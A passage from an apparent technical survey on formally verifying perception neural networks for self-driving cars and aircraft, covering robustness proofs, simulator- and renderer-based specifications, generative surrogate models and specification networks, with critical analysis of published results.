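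The method fills in black wherever the moving camera would see beyond the original picture. Turning the 224-pixel camera used earlier by five degrees leaves a black strip about 22 pixels wide, where a real camera would capture more road or perhaps a pedestrian. The flat-surface formula is also wrong for a camera that shifts sideways in a street, because nearby people then move across the background. Modeling that movement requires a three-dimensional model of the scene.

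The MetaRoom queries in the competition come from such a model, a dense cloud of measured points in indoor rooms. Verifiers proved 93 out of 100, but the queries cover only tiny camera movements, around a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. One likely reason the movements are so small is that the queries contain only the lowest and highest value of each pixel. This discards the link between the pixels, so the verifier has to cover many pictures that no camera movement could produce.

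All these methods still start from a known picture. An engineer can prove that a detector finds a particular pedestrian when the picture is rotated by any angle up to five degrees, and could in principle do the same for fog. But covering a person in different clothes requires a new picture and a new proof.

### What a robustness result is good for

Local robustness is still worth checking. A network that recognises a stop sign but fails to recognise it after a change no person can see has made an error, and we can tell this without a definition of stop signs. If ε is small enough to leave the content of the image intact, robustness is necessary for correct perception, though far from sufficient. A failed check is therefore more informative than a successful one. The 36 counterexamples for traffic signs show faults in networks that did well on ordinary test images.

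Some real disturbances also fit the formula well. In good light, sensor noise changes a pixel by about 1%, which is usually well within 8/255. A proof at that radius covers nearly all the noise a camera would add in such light, in every combination, which no amount of testing could do.

Collins Aerospace gave the competition a benchmark on networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The company considers checking correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended behaviour. The benchmark's robustness queries change between 2 and 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40%. Seven tools settled all 62 queries in the benchmark, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

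These networks read sensor measurements instead of pictures, so Collins could specify more than robustness. Some of its queries require the estimate to move in the right direction when the measurements shift, and others require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the measurements lie in given ranges. As with ACAS Xu, engineers can write such rules because they know what each input means.

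## Can a simulator or renderer supply the set of images?

A driving simulator produces images from scene parameters that people understand, such as where a pedestrian stands and how dense the fog is. An engineer can therefore state which scenes a proof must cover and let the simulator turn them into pixels. Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed this method, called CAMUS, to work around the missing definition of "pedestrian".

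### Describing scenes instead of pixels

Let s be one complete setting of the simulator, g(s) the picture it draws from that setting, and p the network. The property to prove is

for every permitted s, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

In words, for every permitted scene the simulator draws, the network recovers the scene's parameters s with an error of at most ε. This fills both blanks in the incomplete formula "for every x in ?, ?(f(x))". The first blank becomes the set of images the simulator can draw, and the second becomes the requirement that the network's output be within ε of s, which the engineer knows from the start. A pedestrian is then defined as whatever the simulator draws when s includes one.

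In a realistic simulator, s could have thousands or even millions of entries. The engineer can ignore the entries for image noise and decorative details and require the network to recover only, say, the number of pedestrians and their positions.

A made-up simulator with one parameter, the distance d, shows how this works. It uses the camera from earlier, with a focal length of 200 pixels, and draws an adult 1.75 metres tall as a dark column of 350/d pixels, rounded to a whole number. The network counts the dark pixels and outputs 350 divided by the count, so rounding is the only source of error. Between 10 and 40 metres, the error is largest just beyond 36.8 metres, where the column is 9 pixels high and the network outputs 38.9 metres. The error is therefore at most 2.1 metres across that range. The earlier proof about braking from 40 km/h holds if the network overestimates the distance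 by no more than about 2.8 metres, so together the two results show that the car stops in time.

Suppose a child 1.2 metres tall steps into the road. The car brakes when the reported distance falls to 15 metres, which takes a column of 24 pixels. The child fills 24 pixels only from about 10.2 metres away, and the car needs just over 12 metres to stop, so it brakes too late. The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't cover this case because the simulator drew only adults.

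With a simulator, the engineer also has to say what the network can be expected to see. If a pedestrian is completely hidden behind a parked van, the picture is the same as when the pavement is empty. The network gives both scenes the same answer, so it gets at least one of them wrong, and no network can satisfy the property. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that different settings don't need to produce different pictures, because the property tolerates small errors, up to ε. This is true only if settings that share a picture lie within 2ε of each other. Otherwise the engineer has to exclude hidden pedestrians. The simulator can count how many pixels of each person are visible, so the engineer can set an exact, though arbitrary, limit, such as at least 50 visible pixels.

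### Perception and reasoning

CAMUS divides the driving program into a perception part, p, which recovers the scene, and a reasoning part, r, which determines what the car should do. The perception properties to prove are that p recovers enough of the scene, as in the formula above. The reasoning properties to prove are that r obeys rules, such as traffic regulations, and engineers can write these as inequalities, as for ACAS Xu. A manufacturer would prove the perception properties once and the reasoning properties again for each country's traffic rules. For the two proofs to combine, r must tolerate errors of up to ε in p's output.

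Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that this split goes against the practice of training one network to turn pictures directly into steering commands, which can be much more efficient. They compare the split to restrictions that programmers of safety-critical software already accept, such as a ban on loops with no fixed limit.

Their experiment is far simpler than a street scene. A Python script draws square black-and-white pictures that are 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, in which every obstacle is a single white pixel. The bottom half of the picture is the danger zone. A network with two hidden layers should answer "change direction" if there is an obstacle in the danger zone and "no change" otherwise. The researchers gave four general-purpose SMT solvers the network and the condition that every pixel is 0 or 1, and had them search for a missed obstacle, with a limit of one hour. Two solvers,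 YICES and COLIBRI, settled none of the cases. The other two did better:

| Picture width | Possible pictures | Pictures used in training | z3 | CVC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 512 | 461 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
| 5 pixels | 2,672 | 500 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s |
| 7 pixels | 19,650 | 500 | 434 s | timed out |

The solver z3 proved that none of the three networks ever misses an obstacle, even though training had used only a small share of the larger pictures. There are 19,650 ways to place at most three obstacles on 49 pixels, and a laptop could run the network on all of them. But the condition given to the solver, taken literally, allows any number of obstacles, which makes 2⁴⁹ pictures, or about 560 trillion.

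However, the experiment avoids the hard part of the method. An obstacle in the danger zone is already defined in pixels, so the researchers could write the conditions by hand instead of putting the script into the proof. They left the encoding of simulators to future work and also skipped the split between perception and reasoning. Even with these simplifications, going from 5 to 7 pixels made z3 about 14 times slower.

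### Putting a renderer inside the proof

For realistic pictures, the verifier needs a mathematical description of g. A renderer, the part of a simulator that computes the picture, is awkward to describe in a form that verifiers can handle. It computes which of two surfaces is nearer to the camera, and a pixel's colour can jump when the answer changes. It also divides by quantities that may be close to zero. It repeats these steps for every object in the scene.

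One method described by Mitra and colleagues represents the world as a collection of triangles and divides the possible camera positions into regions. The camera captures the same picture from every position in a region, so the network processes that picture only once. But there can be as many regions as there are possible pictures. One analysis of an environment with 800 triangle edges took about an hour. A later version stores a range of values for each pixel instead of a separate picture for each region, and handles much larger scenes.

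Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, apply the same idea of pixel ranges to Gaussian splats. These are scenes that consist of many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software can learn the blobs from photographs, so the scene can be a real garden and not only something an artist has modelled. To colour one pixel, an ordinary splat renderer works as follows:

1. It converts each blob's position and shape from world coordinates to the camera's coordinates.
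2. It projects each blob onto the flat image.
3. It computes how opaque each blob is at this pixel. A blob is most opaque at its centre and fades outwards.
4. It blends the colours, with nearer blobs partly hiding the ones behind them.

Abstract rendering performs these steps for a whole range of camera positions at once, keeping a lower and an upper bound on every intermediate quantity. The first two steps need only linear bounds like those verifiers use for ReLUs, which existing software can already compute.

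Step 3 inverts a matrix that describes the blob's shape, and ordinary bounds on division become very loose when the divisor may be near zero. Li and colleagues replace the inverse with a sum. The single-number version is 1/(1 − u) = 1 + u + u² + …, and stopping after u⁸ leaves an error of at most |u|⁹/(1 − |u|), which is less than one in a million for u up to 0.2. In their matrix example, the bounds narrowed from a width of 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 they found by sampling.

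Step 4 is difficult because the blobs' depth order can change as the camera moves. If the method merged all the possible orders, several blobs could count as frontmost at once, and their colours would add up to an impossible white. Li and colleagues therefore compare the blobs in pairs. If blob j is nearer than blob i, it multiplies i's contribution by 1 − (opacity of j). Otherwise, it leaves i's contribution unchanged. This gives the same colour as sorting for a single camera position, and tighter bounds for a range of positions. In a scene with three blobs, the upper bound on one pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

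### How tight the bounds are

The result is a pair of pictures, one with the darkest and one with the brightest value each pixel can take. Li and colleagues measure the gap between them as a distance between colours, so a gap of 0 means that the colour is known exactly and a gap of 1.73 (√3) means that it could be anything from black to white. Some of their tests, with positions in each scene's own units, were:

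| Scene | Blobs | Camera may move by | Picture size | Run time | Average gap, proved | Average gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree stump | 751,333 | ±0.002 in every direction | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 878,217 | ±0.06 degrees about one axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Garden | 524,407 | ±0.05 along one axis | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Lego bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.1 in every direction | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
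| Pine trees | 113,368 | ±10 along one axis | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The method's ability to handle photographed scenes of this size is impressive, but its bounds are loose. In the garden, the proved gap is about 14 times the sampled one, and the two bounding pictures are closer to allowing every value from black to white than to usefully describing a garden. The stump has the tightest result. If its average gap is spread evenly over the three colours, each value can vary by about ±0.035, close to the 8/255 that verifiers often use for local robustness. An existing verifier might therefore be able to prove something about a network given images of the stump from a camera that hardly moves. Li and colleagues do not verify any network in the paper.

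Dividing the camera's range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer to run. For the pine trees, going from 100 pieces to 200 reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the run time from 48 to 82 minutes. Li and colleagues also found that long, thin blobs cause much of the looseness, and that retraining the scene with a penalty on such blobs tightened the bounds. This changes the scene to make the proof easier, which is acceptable only if somebody checks that the new scene still looks like the real one.

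They compared their method with the one that computes pixel ranges for triangles, using pictures of 49 by 49 pixels. They report that theirs was 2 to 14 times as fast. One street scene took 105 seconds instead of 26 minutes. Their method also handles a camera that turns, while the triangle method handles only one that shifts. They say their method preserves precision, but this depends on the measure. The gap at its worst pixel was usually smaller than the triangle method's, but its average gap was about the same for the smallest movements and up to about five times as large for bigger ones.

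Objects in the scene can vary as well as the camera. In other tests, Li and colleagues let two trees move by a metre, change colour or become more transparent. In the same way, a proof could in principle cover every position of one particular pedestrian in a photographed street.

### Simpler worlds with stronger results

Other researchers have chosen worlds simple enough that one proof can cover the scene, the image and the network. NNLander-VeriF, a method for aircraft that land by camera, models an ideal camera viewing a runway of known dimensions. According to Mitra and colleagues, it rewrites the camera model as a neural network and connects it to the network that flies the aircraft. An ordinary verifier can then analyse the combined network, whose inputs are the aircraft's position and orientation instead of pixels. The camera model includes the runway, so a different environment needs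 a new model.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* allows several objects to move separately. The method cuts each object out of the picture, computes bounds on how the cut-out shifts and turns, and pastes the pieces back together. One test used Acrobot, a simulated pair of jointed arms. The upper arm only rotates, by an angle θ₁. The lower arm rotates by its own angle θ₂ and also moves with the end of the upper arm, to (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the upper arm's length. For example, given θ₁ between 45 and 50 degrees and θ₂ between 10 and 13 degrees, the method computes a range for every pixel, then for the network's command, and then for the arms' next position. It repeats this for each later moment.

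Computing the pixel ranges for one time step took 26 seconds for Acrobot and 4 seconds for a single pendulum, with images of 100 by 100 pixels. The ranges widen with every step because each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation. The method also requires a scene made of separate parts with known movements. This suits two jointed arms on a plain background better than a pedestrian, whose clothes fold and shape changes with every stride. According to the paper, real-world use would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

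Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, want to prove that a network can locate the camera. They consider only images of one flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign, with only black and white pixels. The object is made of polygons, two for a slow-vehicle sign and 19 for a set of runway markings. Their renderer draws the object by projecting its corners onto the image and testing whether each pixel lies inside a polygon. The renderer needs no training because all its numbers come from the camera's data sheet and the object's shape.

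They then test the network p on a regular grid of camera poses (a pose is a position together with an orientation) and extend the result to the poses in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L_g · L_p + 1) + e

Here e is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid's spacing. L_g limits how fast the picture can change with the pose, and L_p limits how fast the network's answer can change with the picture. The remaining term, δ, is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same picture. It accounts for cases like the pedestrian behind the van, where no network can tell the poses apart.

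The grid has six dimensions, three for position and three for orientation, so the number of pictures grows quickly as the grid gets finer. Ten values per dimension make a million pictures. The renderer needs 3.5 milliseconds to draw each picture of the slow-vehicle sign, so drawing all of them takes about an hour. With twenty values per dimension, it would take more than 60 hours.

More basically, the formula needs a finite L_g, which a renderer that draws only black and white cannot have unless its picture never changes. A pixel at the edge of the sign flips from 0 to 1 after an arbitrarily small movement, so its rate of change has no limit. Grey pixels along the edges would repair the argument, but the pictures would no longer be black and white. As stated, the theorem does not establish the guarantee for a sign that moves in the picture.

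Even a repaired theorem would apply only while the whole sign is visible. Santa Cruz and colleagues allow a limited number of wrong pixels, in any arrangement, and say that a large object in front of the sign or a change in the overall light exceeds that limit. To handle background objects, they mask out the parts of the picture where the sign cannot be, which works if little of the clutter lies in the part that remains.

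### Searching for failures instead of proving their absence

Engineers who can't put a renderer into a proof can still run it many times. In Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, a program might have a pedestrian step into the road 10 to 40 metres ahead, with every distance equally likely, while a van stands somewhere along the kerb. Each run picks one scene from this distribution and passes it to a simulator, such as CARLA for driving or X-Plane for flying. VerifAI, the toolkit that accompanies Scenic, runs the system in these scenes and searches for ones where the system breaks a stated safety rule.

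Scenic has an exact meaning, so a program written in it is a formal specification of a set of scenes. VerifAI only needs to run the simulator, not have a mathematical description of it, which makes the approach practical for systems far beyond what the proofs above can handle. Mitra and colleagues describe a search that handled driving systems whose networks had hundreds of millions of parameters. It first replaces the network with a simple approximation and looks for scenes in which a wrong answer from the network would turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one. It then searches only those scenes for pictures that the real network gets wrong. Another technique cuts a long drive into short scenarios, simulates them in parallel and combines the results.

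A failure found this way is a real failure of the system in the simulator, but finding none proves much less. If 3,000 randomly chosen scenes produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, for scenes drawn with the program's probabilities. A fault that appears in one scene in a million would probably go unnoticed, because 3,000 scenes have only a 0.3% chance of including it. A proof covering every scene the program can produce would have to rule out such faults.

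Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a partly automated car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. They doubt that a human test designer would have thought of this combination. Random sampling might miss it, but a proof covering every combination of truck colour and sky brightness would include it, provided the simulator renders glare as the camera records it.

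### From the simulator to the road

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic and VerifAI to test directly whether simulated results hold in reality. They simulated a self-driving car meeting a pedestrian, then repeated selected scenarios with a real car on a test track. About 62% of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and about 93% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

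This is a good result for finding faults, since most of the simulated failures were worth investigating. The remaining 7% matter more to anyone relying on a proof, because in those cases the simulator showed a safe outcome and the real car behaved unsafely. A proof about the simulator would have wrongly marked these scenarios as safe. The test is six years old and covered one car and one simulator, so the percentages do not carry over to current systems. It also measured the behaviour of the whole car, which depends on brakes and tyres as well as images.

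Santa Cruz and colleagues directly compared rendered images of the slow-vehicle sign with photographs. They measured the camera's pose with a motion-capture system and rendered the sign from the same pose. At 640 by 480 pixels, the sign's corners in the two images were up to about 3 pixels apart, and at low resolution they were less than 1 pixel apart. This is a close match for a flat sign of known size in a laboratory.

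A position error of three pixels can still account for a large part of the error a proof tolerates. If a white square 100 pixels wide lands 3 pixels too far to the right, three columns change on each side, and 600 pixels are wrong. Santa Cruz and colleagues measure the difference between black-and-white pictures as the square root of the number of wrong pixels, here about 24, and their bound on the network's error grows by about 24 times L_p. The lower resolution reduces the mismatch in pixels, but it also makes more poses look identical, which increases δ.

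An engineer could build such a tolerance into the CAMUS property by requiring the network to be right for every picture close to one that the simulator draws:

for every permitted s and every x with |x − g(s)| ≤ ν at each pixel, ‖s − p(x)‖ ≤ ε

The proof would then cover a real photograph x of scene s if the simulator's version differed from it by at most ν at each pixel. People can test this condition, unlike a definition of "pedestrian", by photographing a scene, measuring it and rendering it in the simulator. But a tolerance of 8/255 would rarely be enough. A one-degree error in the measured camera angle would make even an excellent simulator fail the test.

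These comparisons also cover only scenes that somebody has photographed. Girard-Satabin and colleagues ask that a simulator be realistic and represent the full variety of situations, and add that it would be difficult to characterise the simulator any further. They note that an engineer can prove the same network correct for several simulators, since all of them have entries for the number and positions of pedestrians. This would expose a network that relies on the quirks of one simulator, but it would not help with anything that every simulator leaves out, such as how reflective strips look to a camera at night.

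## Can a trained network supply it?

Simulators are hard to include in a proof because verifiers handle rendering poorly. Verifiers work best on neural networks, so several groups have trained a network to generate the images that a proof should cover. Others have trained one to recognise those images, which turns a phrase like "contains a stop sign" into something a verifier can compute.

### Joining a generator to the network under test

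A generator G takes a few numbers and outputs an image. Some of the numbers describe the state s, such as the distance to the car ahead. The others, called latent variables and written z, stand for everything else that changes the picture. The engineer feeds G's output into the perception network N, which gives one larger network with only a handful of inputs. For a network that estimates distance, the requirement is

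for every s in S and every z in Z, |N(G(s, z)) − d| ≤ ε

where d is the true distance, which is one of the entries in s. S and Z are boxes, with a lowest and a highest value for each number, so a verifier can accept them as easily as it accepts the inequalities for ACAS Xu. In the earlier formula x = g(s, e), the unlisted influences e had no obvious boundary. Here z replaces them, and z has a boundary because somebody chose one. A generator used in this way is a surrogate for the camera and the scene.

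Serrano and colleagues tried this on a network that estimates how far a car is from a lane marker. Their state consists of that distance and the car's angle to the marker. They took 10,000 pictures in a driving simulator, reduced them to 16 by 16 pixels, and trained a generator to redraw each picture from its distance and angle. They then divided a range of states, from about 0.4 to 3 metres left of the marker and about −2 to 10 degrees, into 400 cells. For each cell, a solver had to prove that the estimate is always within 0.25 metres of the true distance.

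In 208 hours, the verifier proved 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, rather than the list of 256 brightness values it would be in pixel space, so an engineer can see where the network fails. The network failed close to the line at negative angles and almost 3 metres away at positive ones.

A second test added a latent variable for worn paint, which the generator learned from pictures with a gap in the line. With the tolerance doubled to 0.5 metres, the solver proved the property in 89 of 242 cells, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided.

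Serrano and colleagues call the network correct "modulo the learned decoder", meaning the proof holds for the pictures this generator produces. In the first test, they trained the generator and the distance estimator on the same 10,000 pictures, all from a single-lane environment. Neither network was trained on any kind of road missing from those pictures, and the proof can't reveal that gap.

### From one picture to a moving vehicle

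In a moving vehicle, each network output affects the next camera image. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this in an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a wing-mounted camera. Each image has 8 by 16 grey pixels, and the state is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error.

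Their surrogate is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, and training rewards the generator for pictures that the discriminator mistakes for real. The pictures used as real came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. Two latent variables cover differences such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Most verifiers could not handle the generator's convolutional layers, so the researchers trained a simpler network to imitate the generator.

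The proof works on a grid of states:

1. For each cell, a verifier computes the range of steering commands that any state in the cell and any permitted z could produce.
2. The equations of motion give all the cells the aircraft could reach next.
3. A cell is safe if no chain of such steps leads off the runway.

Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and brings it near the centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator can produce.

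This method overestimates how far the aircraft can stray. Suppose the controller halves the aircraft's distance from the centre at each step, so an aircraft at position x moves to 0.5x. An aircraft within 1 metre of the centre will then be within 0.5 metres after one step. But if the method uses only the ranges of x (−1 to 1) and of the correction (−0.5 to 0.5), it gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5, because it leaves out the fact that the correction always points towards the centre. Smaller cells reduce this error, but the method adds more by rounding its result up to whole cells after every step.

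In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced both errors by building the equations of motion into the combined network and chaining several steps together. On the runway task, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. They also introduced an emergency-braking task whose images contain 24 times as many values as the runway images. The older method could not prove any starting state safe on this task.

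Cai and colleagues consider "all images with a car 5 metres ahead" hard to formalise, so they instead verify safety for all the images that one particular GAN can produce. They acknowledge that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world.

### What the latent variables stand for

The range of z determines how much variation a proof covers, so it matters whether anybody knows what z means. For example, a generator might draw two pixels, one of a wall with brightness x₁ = 0.6 and one of a coat with brightness x₂ = 0.2 + 0.01d, which gets closer to the wall's brightness as the distance d grows. A network that computes 40 − 100(x₁ − x₂) recovers d exactly.

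If z is the overall brightness of the scene, it adds the same amount to both pixels and the estimate stays exact. An engineer can let z run from −0.1 to 0.1 and say what the proof covers. Suppose instead that the generator has two latent variables that change the pixels separately. The estimate can be wrong by 2 metres if each variable has a range of ±0.01, and by 20 metres if each has a range of ±0.1. The engineer can make the proof succeed by choosing the smaller range, but cannot say which weather or lighting that range leaves out.

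The latent variables of a GAN are usually of this second kind, because training doesn't tie any of them to sunlight or rain. They can also encode part of the state. Serrano and colleagues had to limit the size of the network that learned their variable for worn paint, because otherwise changing that variable could also have moved the line.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent variables. (They are not the group that defined digits by activation patterns.) A *world model* is a network that learns to produce the observations of an environment, and theirs is deterministic, so it draws exactly one picture for each state. In training, they gave extra weight to the pixels that affect the controller. To find these, they covered one patch of a picture at a time and measured how much the controller's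 command changed. They also penalised any difference between the controller's commands for the drawn picture and for the real one.

On four control tasks, this world model matched the simulated camera better than a GAN did, with a mean squared pixel error 3.2 to 16.6 times lower. It was also much easier to verify. In a braking task, the computed range for the car's safety margin shrank from an average of 1.83 metres to 0.48. Even so, when brake strength also varied, the method settled only 44% of the starting states within its 800-second limit.

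Some of the improvement comes from covering fewer images. With one picture per distance, the proof assumes one kind of light, one kind of weather and one appearance for the car ahead. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may perform poorly under large changes in lighting. They also found that if training gives too much weight to the controller's own responses, the surrogate fits the controller instead of the camera.

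*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but gives it a physical meaning. In its colour model of the braking task, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The sun's height can rescale and shift the brightness of whole layers of the picture, while the position of objects depends on the state. The list of variables therefore shows that the proof covers any sun height by day, but not night, rain or a dirty lens. The proof also lets the sun jump to a new height at every step, 20 times a second. The real sun doesn't move like this, so allowing it makes the proof harder without weakening it.

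### Ten thousand starting points for an emergency stop

In the braking task that Akinwande and colleagues adopted from Cai and colleagues, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another uses this estimate and the car's speed to decide how hard to brake. The range of starting conditions, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, is divided into 10,000 cells.

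Akinwande and colleagues first run thousands of random simulations per cell to look for crashes. For the remaining cells, they compute every state the car could reach. If this is too imprecise, they split the cell or follow several steps at once. They also work backwards from the crash, computing which states could lead to it, and this step produced most of their proofs. The results were:

| Images | Surrogate | Verified by | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
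|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey | the same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Settling every cell of the grey task is a large advance in verification. In the colour task, Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

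But these counts are weaker evidence about perception than they seem. According to the constants in the paper, the car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second even without a braking command, and by 7.93 with full braking. From 30 metres per second, it needs about 57 metres to stop under full braking. Applying these rates to the whole grid gives about 3,300 cells with starting points from which no braking could prevent a crash. In about 3,800 others, the car stops in time even if the network never brakes. The images can therefore affect the outcome in only about 2,900 of the 10,000 cells. More than half of the 6,536 proofs, and most of the crashes, don't depend on the network.

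The colour result also depends on a change to the network's layers. The original task estimates distance with attention layers, the kind used in transformers, which verifiers still handle poorly. Akinwande and colleagues replaced these with convolutional layers. In a separate comparison with a budget of 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres against 0.38 for the convolutional one.

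### How close are the surrogates to the camera?

A surrogate can fail by producing too little variety, which makes proofs easier because they have fewer images to cover. Training a GAN rewards images that look real, and a generator that produced the same convincing runway every time would meet that standard. This failure is called mode collapse, and Katz and colleagues saw signs of it in one of their simplified generators.

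They therefore measured how much their generator leaves out. For each recorded picture, a verifier searches the permitted latent values for the closest picture the generator can produce of the same state. Small distances mean the generator covers the recorded pictures well. This tests the missing step of the safety argument, O ⊆ S, but only for recorded pictures, and only approximately, since the generator almost never reproduces one exactly.

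Akinwande and colleagues compared surrogates on pictures held back from their own models' training. They report the typical pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures:

| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, grey | simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Runway, grey | world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
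| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models did better throughout, although the colour comparison favours them. The colour world model received the true height of the sun for each picture, while the GAN had its latent variables set to the middle of their range. The braking pictures also came from the same simulated drives as the world model's training data, and nobody outside the GAN's project knows which pictures it was trained on.

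Even the best braking surrogate has a typical error of 0.118, nearly four times the 8/255 that robustness proofs often allow. The most complete proof, the only one to settle every cell, used the grey GAN, whose images are the least faithful in the table as measured by structural similarity.

All these scores compare a surrogate with a simulator. Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They also cite work in which failures found in a world model carried over to real robots. That supports using surrogates to look for faults, but a proof also requires that the real system have no faults the surrogate lacks. Geng and colleagues suggest, as future work, a statistical bound on how far the real vehicle's path can deviate from the surrogate's.

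### Recognising a bend from the network's own neurons

A trained network can sort images instead of generating the right ones. Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove that Audi's driving network never suggests steering left when the road bends sharply to the right. They could not describe such a road in pixels, but people could label pictures of one.

They used the labels to train a small extra network, which they call an input property characteriser. It takes the values of neurons near the end of the driving network as input, rather than the picture, and outputs whether the road bends to the right. The verifier then searches for neuron values that make the characteriser output "yes" while the driving network steers left. If there are none, no picture can produce that combination, because every picture reaches the output through those neurons. The verifier can also ignore all the earlier layers,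 which makes a very large network manageable.

The argument holds only if the characteriser is right. Cheng and colleagues require it to classify every training picture correctly and assume it does the same for every possible picture, an assumption they call perfect generalisation. No trained network is known to achieve this on a task like this one, so they also consider what happens when the assumption fails.

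If the characteriser outputs "yes" for a straight road, the proof covers an unnecessary picture, which does no harm. The dangerous error is a "no" for a road that bends. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that a picture shows a bend and the characteriser misses it. The proof holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the driving network behaves safely on any training pictures the characteriser missed.

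This figure can look better than it is, because γ is a share of all pictures. If 1% of pictures contain a pedestrian and the characteriser misses half of those, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, even though the proof leaves out half of the pictures with pedestrians. For a rare danger, the share of dangerous pictures that the characteriser misses is a more useful number.

Cheng and colleagues proved that Audi's network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, provided the neuron values stay within the range seen in the training pictures. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on such a road, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault.

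For some conditions they could not even train a characteriser. One meant to recognise traffic in the adjacent lanes did hardly better than a coin toss. They think this is because a network discards information it doesn't need for its output, so the last layers of a network that plans a path may no longer contain information about neighbouring cars.

If a pedestrian detector's early layers lose the information about a person in dark clothes, the neurons near the output contain no information about that person either. A characteriser that reads those neurons would then probably also output "no pedestrian", so the proof would not cover that image, even though the detector fails on it.

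### A second network inside the formula

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* avoids the shared neurons by training a separate network that reads the picture itself. In the paper's main example, f is a network that controls a car and g is a specification network that recognises stop signs. The property is

for every image x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Both networks are lists of weights and ReLUs, so a verifier can treat them as one large formula. Marabou, an existing verifier, needed only small changes to do this.

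The stop-sign formula is an untested illustration. The experiments used handwritten digits and ten kinds of German traffic sign, with the sign images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. The simplest property was that whenever g recognises a particular sign or digit, f gives the same answer. The verifier proved this for every traffic-sign network tested. For the digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time.

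The success with traffic signs is surprising, since the property covers all of pixel space and two separately trained networks would have to agree even on noise. The paper suggests that the low resolution explains it. Another possible reason is that g rarely or never output "yes". These specification networks had three layers of only five neurons each, and when the task is to recognise one sign among many, a network that always outputs "no" is right about most pictures. Such a g would also make the property true for any f. A proof of this kind therefore needs to be accompanied by how often g recognises the sign.

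The paper also uses an autoencoder to stand in for the operating images. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then reproduce it, and it usually reproduces pictures badly if they are unlike its training pictures. The engineer can therefore limit the proof to pictures that the autoencoder reproduces with a small error. With this condition, the paper shows counterexamples that resemble digits, whereas those the digit networks gave without it were often random noise and none looked close to a real digit. The condition would have helped the experts who had to reject pictures without texture, though an autoencoder can also reproduce some odd pictures well and some real ones badly.

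### Conditions written in words

Engineers have to train a new specification network for each new condition. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures with captions, could make this unnecessary. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, converts a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, and its training on 400 million captioned pictures makes the lists similar when the sentence fits the picture. An engineer could define "contains a pedestrian" to mean that the picture's list is more similar to the list for "a street with a pedestrian" than to the list for "an empty street".

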